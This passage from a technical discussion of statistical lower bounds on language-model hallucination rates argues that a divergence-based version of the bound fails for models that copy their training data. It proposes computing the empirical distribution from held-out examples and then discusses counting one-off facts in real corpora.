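Miao and Kearns also state a version of the bound that replaces true miscalibration with D, their empirical divergence between the training sample and the model. D compares p̂(B), the share of training examples in each bin B, with g(B), the model's total probability for that bin. If this version were correct, a developer could calculate a minimum fabrication rate from a model and its training data alone.

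The natural way to prove it has four steps:

1. Start from the Kalai–Vempala bound, in which miscalibration is approximately half the sum of |p(B) − g(B)| over the bins.
2. Insert the training sample between the source and the model. The distance from p to g is at most the distance from p to p̂ plus the distance from p̂ to g.
3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which states that the distance from p̂ to g is at most √(D/2) when D uses natural logarithms.
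4. Treat the distance from p to p̂ as sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The simplest form of the result is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − √(D/2) − error terms

The sampling error in the last step depends on the number of bins. If the bins are fixed before sampling, the average distance between p and p̂ is at most ½√(b/n) for b bins and n examples. About 88 of the logarithmic bins cover all probabilities from 1 down to 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the average sampling error is then at most 0.047, which seems a small error to accept in exchange for not needing to know the source.

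### The test with a copying model

A model that only copies its training data is a counterexample to this argument. Suppose the source contains 100,000 equally common facts among a vast number of possible statements, and the training data is 10,000 examples drawn from it. The monofact rate and the missing mass are both about 0.90. The model prints a random training example, so its fabrication rate is zero.

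The model assigns a probability of 1/10,000 to a fact that appears once in the sample, 2/10,000 to a fact that appears twice, and so on. Each bin's share of the training examples therefore equals its share of the model's probability, so the divergence D is zero. With 0.05 for the sampling term and 0.05 for the bins, the formula gives a fabrication rate of at least 0.80, but the actual rate is zero.

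The original bound handles this model correctly. The source assigns a probability of 0.90 to facts that the copier never prints, so the copier's true miscalibration is about 0.90 and the minimum fabrication rate is zero. The new version fails this test with any middle term that is zero when D is zero.

The mistake is in the fourth step. The estimate of 0.047 holds for bins fixed before the sample is drawn. The bins here depend on the model's probabilities, which the model learned from the sample. For the copier, the bins with positive probability contain exactly the training examples, but only 10% of new examples from the source would fall in them. The gap between p̂ and p is therefore 0.90, and drawing the sample again would not reduce it, because the copier's bins would change to match the new sample.

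The formula also fails when every probability is above zero. If the model copies 99.9% of the time and otherwise prints a random statement, D is about 0.001 and √(D/2) is about 0.02. The formula still gives a minimum fabrication rate of nearly 80%, although the model fabricates only 0.1% of the time.

Real models can come close to this case. In Das and Srivastava's replication, the models that used three or more previous items rarely wrote anything new, so they were nearly copiers. If the sample was 10,000 equally likely draws from the 10,000 biographies, its monofact rate was about 37%, and the formula would have given a minimum fabrication rate of 27%.

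The full proof is in the supporting information of the PNAS article. A condition stated there could make the theorem hold only by excluding models that copy. For example, it could require that the bins not depend on the sample, or that each training example have little influence on the model, which differential privacy would guarantee. But such a condition would also exclude many models that developers might want to check, since large networks memorise part of their training data.

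Miao and Kearns found a strong correlation between D and true miscalibration, but the two measures can diverge. As the monofact rate rose in the film sweep, the missing mass grew, which raised true miscalibration. The models also wrote more spliced statements, which moved them away from their training sample and raised D. The measures agree as long as splicing increases along with missing mass. When a model becomes better at copying, D falls while true miscalibration stays high. Repeated passes through a small fine-tuning set encourage this copying.

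Calculating p̂ from held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training, repairs the formula. The bins then no longer depend on those examples, so the fourth step is sound. For the model that copies 99.9% of the time, about 90% of the held-out examples would fall among statements to which the model gives a total probability of 0.001. D would rise from 0.001 to about 5.9, and √(D/2) to 1.7. The bound would then be negative, as it should be for a model that hardly ever fabricates.

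The auditor's check that Kalai and colleagues suggest for the prompted theorem needs the same precaution. If the auditor reuses the model's training examples, a model that only copies its training data passes with a miscalibration gap of zero, because its training examples and its outputs are all above the probability threshold. With new examples, the gap would equal the missing mass.

Their argument that pretraining leaves this gap small has a similar limit. It concerns a model's loss on the source as a whole, but a network trained repeatedly on the same texts minimises its loss on those texts instead. So the argument is more convincing for a single pass through a huge corpus than for fine-tuning on 10,000 biographies.

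The issue matters in practice because other researchers may rely on the estimate. Das and Srivastava cite Miao and Kearns's methods as a way to estimate miscalibration when the source is unknown.

### One-off facts in real training data

All these comparisons use invented sources or small collections. The most direct application of the theorem would be to count the one-off facts in a real pretraining corpus and compare the result with the fabrication rate of a model trained on it. None of the groups that have tested the theorem so far has published such a comparison, though someone outside this line of research may have made one. The numbers usually quoted are hypothetical. One is the 2025 paper's figure of 20% of birthdays. Another is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about what someone ate for lunch might appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent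 about half of the lunch posts it writes.

Kalai and Vempala give reasons to expect many one-off facts even in a corpus as large as the web. Public meeting notes, for instance, contain unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They also observe that in power-law data a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset.

The monofact rate can still fall as the data grows, because it is the number of one-off facts divided by the number of examples, n, not by the number of distinct facts. In typical power-law data, the number of distinct facts grows like n^β, with β below 1, and a share β of them appears once. The monofact rate then falls like n^(β−1). If β is 0.5, half of the distinct facts are one-offs at any size, but 100 times as much data cuts the monofact rate to a tenth. If β is 0.9, the same increase cuts it only to 63%. Without a count, nobody knows which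 value of β is closer for birthdays, lunches or references.

Counting only one kind of fact would also give a very small number, because the theorem divides by all the documents in the corpus. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents. Two million of them say what somebody had for lunch, and one million of those lunches appear nowhere else. The monofact rate for lunches is 0.001. The sampling term is 0.00017, so if the rarity term is negligible, at least 0.08% of everything a calibrated model writes must be false statements about lunch. If the model writes about lunch as often as the corpus does, that is about 40% of its statements about lunch.

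In this calculation, a miscalibration of only 0.001 for this kind of fact would cancel the whole minimum, and none of the experiments measured calibration nearly that precisely. The rarity term must also be tiny, and keeping it below 0.0001 requires at least 600,000 false statements for each true one. Statements about lunches may meet that condition if they include the dish, the place and the date. Statements about birthdays don't, because each true date has only 364 false ones, which makes the rarity term 0.16, or 160 times the monofact rate in the example.

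The prompted theorem suits real corpora better. It can be applied to questions about birthdays as a separate set of prompts, so the singleton rate stays large. Its correction for the number of wrong answers is only 2/364, or about 0.005. Applying it still requires finding every passage that answers a given question, however it is worded, and deciding which copies of a web page count as separate examples.

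Das and Srivastava note that the training data of commercial models is rarely available, but open corpora exist. GPT-J, the model that Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned, was trained on The Pile, a public collection of text with a known cut-off date. One could pick a type of fact, search The Pile for every instance of it and then ask GPT-J for the same facts.

For large corpora, Das and Srivastava also tried a check that takes less work and avoids counting facts. They used a small language model to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) that represents its meaning. They counted a generated text as new only if its similarity to every training text was below 0.95, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In their customer review experiment, this measure closely followed the share of outputs that judges rejected.

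The check might work less well for the facts the theorem is about. Moving Ada's birthday from 3 May to 4 May barely changes a sentence's meaning by this kind of measure, so the check could treat a fabricated date as a copy of the true one.
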